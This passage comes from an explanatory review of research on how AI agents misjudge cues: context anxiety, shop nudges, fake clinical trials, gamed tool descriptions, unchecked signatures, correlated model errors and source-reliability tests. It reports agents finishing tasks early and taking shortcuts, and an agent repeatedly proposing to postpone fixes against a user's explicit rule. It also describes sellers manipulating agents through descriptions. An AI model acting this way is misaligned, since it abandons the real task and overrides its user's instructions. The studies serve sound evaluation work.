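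Stopping early is easier to observe. On one computer task in AgentTime, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. This was unusual, since about two-thirds of tasks had the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

Agents may stop early for reasons unrelated to time. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested coding agents that had to keep building on their own code. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and agents cited the limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of a large sample of final reports. Most agents seem to have stopped because they judged the work complete. A better sense of time would not correct this misjudgment of quality.

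### Hurrying near the context limit

Two case reports describe agents that seemed to hurry without good reason. They show that such behavior occurs, but not how common it is.

The first dates from September 2025, when Cognition rebuilt Devin around the new Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, wrote that the model worked so differently that Cognition had to rethink Devin's design. According to fischerafael's summary in *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition's longer post on the rebuild reported that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it seemed to be running out of context window. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. To counter this, Cognition enabled a million-token window but let the model use only 200,000 tokens, so that the limit always seemed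 far away.

This behavior became known as context anxiety. The name describes how the model acted and isn't evidence of a feeling. Anthropic saw the same behavior in its work on long programming tasks. Summarizing the older text was not enough to stop it, so engineers had the harness clear the context window and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. The next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly didn't behave this way. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behavior "was gone" and that clearing the window had become unnecessary.

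Later models still show a milder form of this behavior. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) measured how full the context window was when models first chose to compact their history. When told to consider compacting only at 85%, most models waited until they were close to that point. Without that instruction, the median in a 128,000-token window fell to 29% for Kimi and 16% for Opus, while GPT changed less. Compacting early is less serious than abandoning a task and can save tokens, but it can also discard information the agent needs later.

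*Lost in Context* (2026) found that models gave fewer correct answers to puzzles when their written reasoning showed signs of context anxiety. They also wrote less, even when the puzzle called for a longer answer. This is only an association, and harder puzzles could cause both the signs of anxiety and the errors.

According to *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, a direct cause of early compaction is that developers train many models to keep their context short. Models might also have learned to hurry from people, who write a lot about rushing to finish before time runs out, but this would be a less direct cause. Hurrying is reasonable when space really is running out, but Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how much space it had.

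### A deadline nobody set

The second case report, an article published by O'Reilly, comes from a software developer who was using Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to plan releases of an open-source project. There was no deadline, and the developer had told the model that every outstanding fix had to go into the current release. But the model kept proposing to ship what was ready and postpone the rest to a next version that nobody had planned. A search of about six weeks of chats found more than a dozen such proposals.

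The rule was still in the context. In one message, the model restated it accurately but listed some items as acceptable to postpone. A separate coding agent with its own context offered similar choices, so one overlong conversation can't fully explain the behavior.

When the developer asked the model to review what had gone wrong, it wrote that it had felt pressure to deliver quickly and that the pressure was "self-imposed". As the developer points out, this pressure may not be the real cause.

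The developer came to think hurry was only part of the problem. The model ended nearly every response by proposing something else to do, and shipping the release was often the obvious next step. A colleague suggested the model was trying to close every open question, and that moving a fix to an imaginary release made it look settled. Software teams also routinely postpone fixes when they are short of time, and the model could have learned this routine from human writing without the reason for it. Post-training that rewards finished-looking work could produce the same behavior.

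The developer eventually told the model to stop when a piece of work was done, without proposing a next step or planning future versions. This instruction did not mention deadlines, and the old pattern had not returned by the time of writing. This slightly favors the view that the model was following a habit of ending responses that way, rather than a mistaken belief about time.

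## Agents in shops and interfaces built for people

The developer in that last case read each proposal and could reject it, but an agent that buys, installs or pays may act before anyone has read what it plans to do.

### What acting changes

When a model acts as an agent, its errors directly affect orders or computer systems, whereas a wrong answer in a chat does harm only if the reader believes and acts on it.

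People who profit from an agent's choices often write the cues it sees. A seller can test many product descriptions on the same model that shoppers use and keep the one that sells best. Copies of a model make the same mistakes, so a flaw in a popular agent can misdirect thousands of purchases in a day.

Some actions are harder to reverse than buying a kettle, which the shop will take back. For example, nobody can retrieve a password once a malicious program has sent it to a stranger. Mistakes may also go unnoticed. People delegate shopping to avoid reading product pages, so they will rarely find out that a better kettle was listed one row below the one the agent chose.

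### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can't verify everything. A simple rule is to check a cue when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the cue is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $6 pack of batteries because the shop has tagged it "Overall Pick". There is a 20% chance that the tag is on a worse pack, which would cost the user about $1 in value, so the expected loss is 20 cents. If comparing the other packs costs 30 cents in computing and delay, the agent should buy the tagged pack without comparing.

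Now suppose the agent is about to install a software package that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious. Cleaning up a malicious package would cost $50,000, so the expected loss is $10, and a $1 check is worth it. The package is a thousand times less likely to be malicious than the tag is to be wrong, but the possible loss is 50,000 times larger. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a package also brings in every other package it relies on, along with their bugs and security holes.

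The rule needs adjusting in practice. If a check catches only a share *d* of wrong cues, its benefit is *p* × *d* × *L*. The share *d* is close to zero when the check compares a page with others that copied it. Free returns reduce *L*. If 10,000 copies of an agent are about to buy the same batteries, their combined expected loss is $2,000, so their developer would benefit from checking the tag once for all of them. The rule can also raise *p*, because a seller who knows that agents don't check cheap goods has a reason to make false claims about them.

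### A shop with shuffled shelves

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop called ACES to measure what makes an agent pick one product over another. The agent saw a page with eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one for a typical person with no special requirements. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, including toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the positions, assigned tags at random, and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews.

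They then fitted a model in which each product has a score *U*, the sum of the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed value for the product itself. The chance that the agent chooses product *j* is

P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. If the products were identical except for position, the estimates would imply these chances:

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
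|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% |

An agent that ignored position would choose each position 12.5% of the time and the bottom row half the time. All three models favored the top row, which is sensible in shops that list the best matches first. But they favored different columns, which is hard to explain by a single habit learned from human shoppers. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

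Choosing by position does no harm when the products are identical. But for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price, so a user could pay much more because of where a product was on the page. For Gemini, the move offset a price increase of only about 17%.

A "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 8% and 9%. An "Overall Pick" tag raised the same 10% chance to 20% for GPT-4.1, 24% for Claude and 43% for Gemini. Both reactions are reasonable if a shop awards endorsements on merit and sells advertising. The tags in this test were random, but the agents had no access to that information.

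Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce its effect. Adding an instruction to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some of the position effect remained. It also remained when the agents received the products as a text list instead of a picture of a web page, so page layout can't be the only cause.

The agents also sometimes made plain mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 higher than otherwise identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials.

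Allouah and colleagues also showed how a seller could exploit such agents. They gave another model the sales shares of all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new description made no significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product and buying agent. The gains in the rest were large, including almost 24 percentage points for an iPhone case when Gemini was the buyer. The experiments used 2025 models and had no human shoppers for comparison.

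### Are agents easier to steer than people?

A nudge is a way of presenting options that steers people's choices without removing any. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compared eight models with people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. Players chose between baskets of prizes whose contents were hidden, and could spend points to reveal some of the contents.

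In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it had no label and 88% when it was the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did. In other rounds, the game suggested a basket at the start. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time.

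The models followed both cues readily, and whether this did any harm depended on the cue. The default was always the basket with the most prizes, and it raised GPT-4o Mini's average earnings from 143 points to 180, about the same as the 175 that people earned with it. The early suggestion was for a randomly chosen basket. GPT-4o earned 171 points without it and no more than 159 with it, while people earned about 171 either way.

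*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a second study, used a realistic web shop. Seventeen models and 30 people chose between products in the same 50 pairs, some with an added line such as "This product is a best seller!" The line made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The effect was larger in eight models, reaching 37 points in Claude Sonnet 4, and smaller in the other nine, so this experiment does not show that agents in general are easier to nudge than people.

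The difference between people and models was much clearer for customer ratings. A higher rating made people 5 percentage points more likely to choose a product, which could be due to chance, but the increase was more than 20 points in 15 of the 17 models and 81 in o4-mini. Relying on ratings can be reasonable, although the researchers cite evidence that ratings are often a poor guide to more objective measures of quality.

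The agents' choices looked rather like take-the-best, a rule that uses one cue at a time. The agents usually put ratings first. When the researchers paired products with equal ratings, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper one rose from 30 points to 93. When prices were equal too, the effect of nudges on GPT-5 rose from 13 points in the ordinary pairs to 53. These results don't settle which rule the models follow, because a rule that adds up all the cues would also give minor cues more influence when the major ones are tied. But larger gaps in rating or price had little more effect than small ones, which fits take-the-best better.

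If nudges mainly decide between products that otherwise look equally good, most of the resulting mistakes will cost buyers little. But the agents put so much weight on ratings that a seller who also buys fake reviews could cause more expensive mistakes.

Cherep and colleagues found that adding a sentence to the prompt saying the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of nudges in six of the models. This worked far better than the instruction in ACES to ignore position. This may be because a model can disregard a separate claim about a product but has to read a list in some order.

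### More reasoning, different influences

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents become harder to steer when they think for longer. They had 3,600 agents use a web browser to buy ingredients for a meal with friends from a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories, giving 21,600 choices in total.

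The agents used six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Half of the agents had reasoning off and half had it set to high. A third of the agents saw a plain shop, a third found one product in each category already selected, and a third saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

The design comes from an experiment on people and from dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into a fast, automatic mode and a slow, reflective one. In it, a preselected option works on the automatic mode because keeping it takes no thought, while information about other customers works on the reflective mode because a person has to think about it. The researchers therefore predicted that reasoning would weaken the influence of a preselected option and strengthen that of information about other customers.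 They used the theory only to predict behavior and did not claim that models have these modes.

The nudge targeted each product for half of the agents, so if it had no effect, agents should choose the targeted product about 50% of the time.

| What the agents saw | Chose the target, no reasoning | Chose the target, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain shop | about 50% | about 50% |
| Target already selected | 92% | 86% |
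| Target labeled highest in satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions were right. Reasoning cut the odds of keeping a preselected product by about half and multiplied the odds of choosing the labeled one by 1.7. These are changes of only 6 and 2 percentage points, partly because nearly all of the agents already chose the labeled product without reasoning.

The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the preselection no longer had a visible effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised the share of choices that followed the satisfaction label from 91% to 99%. Reasoning weakened the effect of defaults mainly in the larger models and strengthened the effect of the label mainly in the smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted this split and treat it as tentative. Claude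 Sonnet 4.6 always chose the labeled product, with or without reasoning, so reasoning could not have raised its rate.

These results may have a simpler explanation than dual-process theory. The preselection of a carton of milk is almost no evidence about the milk, whereas a label reporting high customer satisfaction is a good reason to buy it if the label is true. An agent that thinks about its choice should therefore give less weight to the preselection and more to the label. The label was uninformative in this shop because the researchers had assigned it at random, but the agent could not have worked that out from the page.

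This may also explain why reasoning models herded less in the song experiment, where an agent could work out that the recommendation count was weak evidence of quality. Reasoning can help an agent judge whether a claim would matter if true, but the agent usually needs outside evidence to find out whether it is true.

### Claims that look like evidence

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested which kinds of false claim work best. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, rating and description, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials.

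This preference for known brands resembles the recognition cue people use to judge the size of Swiss cities. A brand that a model has read about has at least existed long enough for people to write about it, so choosing it is a reasonable way to break a tie. The preference was also easy to overcome, since an invented brand won half the time when its rating was less than a tenth of a star higher.

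The researchers then kept the products identical and added sales copy to an invented brand's description. Without the sales copy, the invented brand won about 4% of the time.

| Type of sales copy | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as a clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Social proof, such as user testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% | 51% |
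| Anchoring | 0% | 34% | 3% | 13% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 12% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 25% | 2% | 10% |

Copy that resembled evidence worked much better than sales pressure. Claude and Gemini almost entirely ignored pressure, which is sensible because limited stock is little evidence of a moisturizer's quality. A real clinical trial would be a good reason to choose a product, but these trials were made up. On average, an invented trial helped the seller as much as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15% discount. The wording of a claim matters here, much as the word "verified" did in the trivia tests.

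Claude seemed to discount exaggerated claims. It chose the invented brand 14% of the time with subtle authority claims, 55% with moderate ones and 9% with aggressive ones. GPT-4o-mini's rate kept rising, to 92.5% with aggressive claims. Chu and Hou treat these patterns as exploratory because they tested only three levels of intensity.

They also tested what happens when competitors copy the tactic. When one invented brand used authority claims, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. The real brand's share recovered to 94% when all nine used them, because the claims no longer distinguished one product from another. Each brand still had a reason to use the claims, since brands without them received no recommendations once others had started. A company with a genuine trial would presumably have trouble standing out in such a market. A buyer who could check the trials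 would help that company, but the models in this experiment had only the descriptions.

### Bought stars and unread signatures

Software developers have a similar problem when they choose between packages they don't have time to inspect. Many look at a project's stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Users star projects they like or want to find again, but sellers also offer fake stars cheaply.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether faking a software package's popularity leads more people to download it. They took 622 new Python packages, added stars from acquaintances to 100 chosen at random, and also bought stars for some of those 100. By the end, the packages with only acquaintances' stars had a median of about 19 more stars than the untreated ones, and those that also had bought stars had about 69 more. Downloads did not detectably change over the following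 months. In a second experiment, they downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times and again found no effect on later downloads.

They suggest that developers are careful because a bad package can break their own work, and that many know stars can be bought. However, the fake boosts were modest, and the experiments could not detect small effects. Even one company installing malware could be serious, and these figures might not show it. New, obscure packages may also have had too few visitors for the stars to matter.

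Shen and Sood propose repeating the test on coding agents, which often install packages with little human oversight. An agent may be less wary than a developer who has to live with the consequences, but an agent that chooses a library from memory never sees its stars. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites an argument that models tend to use widely adopted libraries and overlook less popular ones that do the same job. Buying stars for a new package would not change what a model has already learned.

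The closest experiments test how agents choose tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets independent developers offer tools to any model. The agent sees a tool's name, description and inputs, but not its code. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) found that rewriting a tool's description could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than ten times as often as a competitor with the original description. *BiasBusters* (2025) found biases in every model it tested. Some strongly favored one provider, and others favored tools near the top of the list.

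Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer models with equivalent tools that differed in only one detail. The list of inputs usually mattered most. When one email tool called the address field "to" and the other called it "recipient_id", the models chose the second only 1% to 10% of the time. When the second tool called the field "receiver" instead, they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Avoiding "recipient_id" is fairly sensible, since it sounds like an account number and the user had given an email address. All five models also chose the right tool when only one could send a copy to a second person, even if it was listed second.

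When tools differed only in name, the models often picked the first one listed. Reasoning was off or minimal in these tests. The results show that a developer can get agents to use a tool more by changing a few words. They don't show that bought stars would sway agents, because none of the tools had a popularity count.

Good evidence doesn't help an agent that doesn't check it. A software project can publish a cryptographic signature, which lets anyone with the project's public key confirm that a file comes from the project's maintainers. Signatures are very hard to forge, unlike stars or sales copy. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked agents to install six real research programs. Some copies had valid signatures or similar proofs of origin, some had proofs from the wrong issuer, and some had none.

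Across three models, the agents opened any such proof before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials. They never ran a command to verify one, so they couldn't have told a genuine signature from a forgery. A harness that required approval before each command made no real difference. Shan also ran 216 trials with stronger models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of them verified anything either.

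This doesn't show that the agents were more careless than people, because there was no human comparison and the user had already chosen the program. Signatures are also rare in this field. Shan found that only two of the 30 research projects in an earlier sample published signed releases, so an agent that learned from such projects would have had little reason to look for signatures. But the cost rule suggests the agents should have checked when a signature was there. A whole session cost about 10 cents with the model that opened proofs most often and $1 with the most capable one, so a check within a session would probably have cost less than the $10 expected loss in the earlier example.

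### When different models make the same mistake

One precaution is to have a second model from another company check the first. This helps more when the two make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

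Even models that err independently would choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Still, shared errors limit what a second model can catch. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same problem in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

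*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.77, they are worth only about 1.2, so the second and third models add very little. Some of the correlation may come from events that would have surprised any forecaster, and the human figure comes from other research.

Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 difficult science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, and all four were wrong on six of them. The models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared, although the sample was too small to show that they shared more errors than chance would produce.

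Shared judgments can also affect people who deal with many agents at once. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms use randomly chosen models to rank applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, and accurate firms would have agreed about them too. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had little chance of finding a firm that ranked them differently.

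In ACES, GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the second and third, so comparing their choices could reveal that position had influenced one of them. Comparing models would be less useful against a made-up clinical trial, which persuaded all three models that Chu and Hou tested. A second model that reads the same false claim may make the same recommendation as the first.

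## Detecting a misfiring shortcut

Comparing models can miss mistakes they share, so researchers also experiment on a single model, varying the cue it sees and how reliable that cue is.

### A test in three steps

Suppose we want to know whether the museum agent trusts the word "verified" too much.

1. Change only the cue. We show the agent two pages that give different closing times, with the word on one of them. Then we move the word to the other page and measure how much the agent's choice changes.
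2. Change how valid the cue is. We add a record of how the label has performed in the past. In one version it was right 19 times out of 20, and in the other 10 times out of 20. We measure the agent's reliance on the label in each version.
3. Ask the model. In a separate session, we show it the same record and ask how often the label was right.

If the agent chooses a page in 80% of runs when that page has the label and in 20% when the other page has it, its reliance on the label is 60 percentage points. We can't tell from that figure whether the agent is making a mistake, because trusting the label is sensible if the site's staff check every entry but not if the site adds the label automatically. The randomized shop experiments had this limitation.

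The other two steps help to separate good sense from several kinds of failure:

| Reliance on a good label | Reliance on a worthless label | Answers about the record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Right | The agent relies on the label selectively |
| High | High | Wrong | It doesn't recognize that the label is worthless |
| High | High | Right | It can tell, but doesn't use this when it chooses |
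| Low | Low | Right | It ignores a cue that could help it |

One of the two validities should be well above the agent's confidence in its own answer and the other well below it. If both were above it, the agent would be right to follow the label each time, so a lack of change would not indicate poor judgment.

### Identifying the better source and ignoring it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran the fullest test of this kind, with 13 models and 500 fictional scenarios. In one scenario, the model must decide whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, and two observers later report different locations. The model also sees how each observer did in eight earlier verified cases. One was right seven times and the other four, which is no better than chance.

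The researchers then exchanged the two histories and left the reports alone. If we call the two locations A and B, the effect of the swap is

swap effect = P(model chooses B when B's observer has the better history) − P(model chooses B when A's observer has it)

A model that ignores the histories scores 0 points, and one that always sides with the better observer scores 100. In separate requests, the researchers asked which observer had been right more often. These are the results for the eight models that could nearly always tell, from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

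| Model | Identified the better observer | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Occasional misreadings can't explain the low scores. When the researchers counted only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B identified the better observer under both arrangements, its swap effect was still 0.7 points.

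A low swap effect is not necessarily a mistake, and Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these questions. A reader might start by assuming that the binder probably hasn't moved since 10:00. Suppose the better observer reports that it has moved and the other reports that it hasn't. The better observer's report multiplies the odds of a move by 7 (7/8 ÷ 1/8), and the other observer's report doesn't change them. If the reader initially put the chance of a move below 1 in 8, the binder is still probably where it was, and the reader would give the same answer whichever observer had the better history.

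The recognition scores also cover only observers with different histories, which makes them less impressive than they look. When both observers had the same history, Qwen3.5-27B never answered that they were equal. In a separate test that asked for the exact number of correct reports, it gave the right number for both observers only 54.5% of the time. A test should therefore include questions where the right answer is that the sources are equally reliable.

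The Qwen models answered without reasoning first, while most of the commercial models ran on their providers' own settings. This may have caused some of the difference between the two groups.

### Event time, text order and repetition

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to separate the time of an event from its place in the text, two cues that usually go together. They put a report either before or after the trusted 10:00 record, and dated the event it described to either 08:00 or 12:00. Only a report about 12:00 can update the 10:00 record, wherever the report appears in the text.

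GPT-6 Sol handled this almost perfectly. Changing the event's time changed its choices by 99.8 points, and changing the order of the text made practically no difference. The event's time changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 52.3 points, but the model also favored whichever text came later by 43.7 points. InternVL3.5-14B, another open model, favored the earlier text by 39.4 points. Whether an agent like Qwen3.5-27B handles the supplier's corrected bills properly could depend on whether it happens to open the documents in chronological order.

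To separate repetition from independent evidence, the researchers started with one messenger passing on one observation. Then the same messenger repeated it, then a second messenger passed on the same observation, and finally the second messenger passed on a separate observation instead. Each column shows the change from the previous arrangement, in percentage points:

| Model | Same messenger repeats it | Second messenger, same observation | Second messenger, separate observation |
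|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |

All four models responded most to the separate observation, which was the only new evidence. This result is more encouraging than those from the experiments in which models trusted a majority from their own family, though these scenarios stated where every report came from. Claude Opus 4.7 also gave considerable weight to one messenger repeating itself, while GPT-6 Sol moved in the opposite direction, as if repetition counted against the report.

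GPT-5.4 hardly used the observers' histories but was the most sensitive of the four to independence. A model that misuses one cue may use another well, so developers can't learn much from a single gullibility score. They would also learn little from questions with a clear answer, because all eight models in the first table chose correctly at least 96% of the time when Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record for 14:00 itself.

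### Changing how a model uses a cue

The researchers then tested whether they could make three Qwen models use the histories by inserting text just before the final question. They tried four versions, none of which added new evidence. The first was irrelevant text, as a control. The second restated the relevant facts in prose, and the third listed them in a ledger, grouped by source. The fourth was the ledger with a general rule to consider each source's history, the quality and independence of the evidence and when the events happened, and not to decide by the order of the text.

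| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The figures are swap effects in percentage points, over all 500 scenarios. Repeating the facts made the two larger models use them to some extent. Since the facts were the same as before, this counts against the idea that the models had weighed the histories and sensibly decided to stay with the 10:00 record. Arranging the facts in a ledger made little further difference, but adding the rule made a large one. The rule stated which cues matter without favoring either answer, so the result shows that the models can use a history when told to, but not that they would recognize when to use one without being told.

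The smallest model never used the histories, but the rule raised its response to a separate observation from 36 points to 58. The rule also had a drawback in Qwen3.5-27B, whose response to the time of the event fell from 82 points to 71.

Adding irrelevant text as a control reduced the effect of text order from 41.8 points to 16.0 in Qwen3.5-27B but increased it from 16.7 to 34.9 in Qwen3.5-9B. Without this control, the researchers could have credited the restated facts with changes that almost any extra text would have caused. The experiment that added artificial dates to search results had no such control.

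### Impossible statistics in company

An agent rarely has a verified track record for each source, so it often has to judge a message by its content. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six models notice when a message contains statistics that can't be right.

The models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave their own estimate. In one version, three sources put a startup's customer retention at 80%, 82% and 85%, while an analyst put it at 49%. The analyst described a study of 2,400 accounts and gave a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Sampling error alone in a study of that size is about 2 points in either direction, so the interval is more than 60 times too narrow and would require over ten million accounts.

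Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the others. The index is 0 if the estimate equals the others' average and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. In the startup example, *c* is 82.3 and *a* is 49, so an estimate of 60 gives −22.3 / −33.3, or 0.67.

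Claude Opus 4.5 had an average index of 0.67 when the analyst's statistics were impossible and 0.68 when they were valid. Yet when the researchers showed it the startup claim alone and asked for a statistical review, it identified the impossible interval every time. All six models did so in at least 95% of reviews. (They also criticized every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.)

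The failure also occurred outside startups, in a scenario about the spread of a disease where an analyst reported a correlation too high for the data. Five of the models identified the error in at least 75% of reviews, but the analyst was about as influential as one with valid statistics. A marketing scenario is weaker evidence that models fail to use an ability they have, because they mostly lacked the ability there. Its impossible p-value was so hard to spot that no model identified it in more than 23% of reviews.

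Much of the analyst's influence came from the description of the study, which is reasonable to give weight to. When asked which source was most credible, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst 23% of the time after a bare claim and 97% after a description of the method with no statistics. Adding impossible statistics lowered this slightly, to 84%. Most of the other models chose the analyst more often with impossible statistics than with none. Overall, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

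The researchers could read the reasoning of five of the models. In the startup scenario, these models questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases. When they did, they still endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval suspicious and wrote "Something seems off", but then estimated 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's 49%.

### Telling the models to check

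The comparison so far changes both the setting and the instruction. The model reviewing a single claim was asked to look for errors, while the model in the chat was asked for an estimate, so the chat model may have just followed its instruction. To test this, Pradhan and Goley tried three additional instructions in the chat.

Telling the models to think carefully and evaluate all the sources helped little. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent mostly made them more distrustful in general. This instruction lowered Sonnet 4.5's index by 0.15 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.17 when they were valid. Opus 4.5 was the main exception, as its index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

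The last instruction was a checklist of the exact tests that would reveal the flaws:

| Model | Impossible statistics, before → after | Valid statistics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
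| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction made the models discerning. This seems too harsh for the checklist, since it widened the gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics in all six models. GPT-5.4 gave much less weight to impossible statistics and almost as much to valid ones as before. But the two larger Claude models also gave much less weight to valid statistics, and Qwen and OLMo gave more weight to impossible ones than they had without any instruction. Pradhan and Goley also point out that the checklist is unrealistic, because whoever writes it has to know the flaw in advance.

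Each cue is worth testing twice, once in isolation and once with everything else the agent would see. These models almost always catch an impossible confidence interval in a single claim, so a developer who tested them only that way might reasonably have expected them to catch one during an agent's task. Zhang and colleagues tested in context, asking about the observers after presenting the whole scenario. If a model fails only in context, more training in statistics is unlikely to help it much.

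### What internal probes add

Behavior alone doesn't show whether a model fails to detect a flaw or detects it but doesn't act on it. To distinguish these cases, Pradhan and Goley examined the activations of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. They found directions much as Kumar and Chopra did, but used each direction as a probe rather than removing it. A probe is a simple classifier, which here sorts prompts by how far their activations lie along the direction.

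Each probe was trained on one scenario and tested on another. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of prompts in the right order, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe for whether the analyst's method suited the question scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo, even with four sources in the chat. Probes for whether the statistics were possible averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the models saw the claim alone, but fell to 0.52 and 0.56 with four sources.

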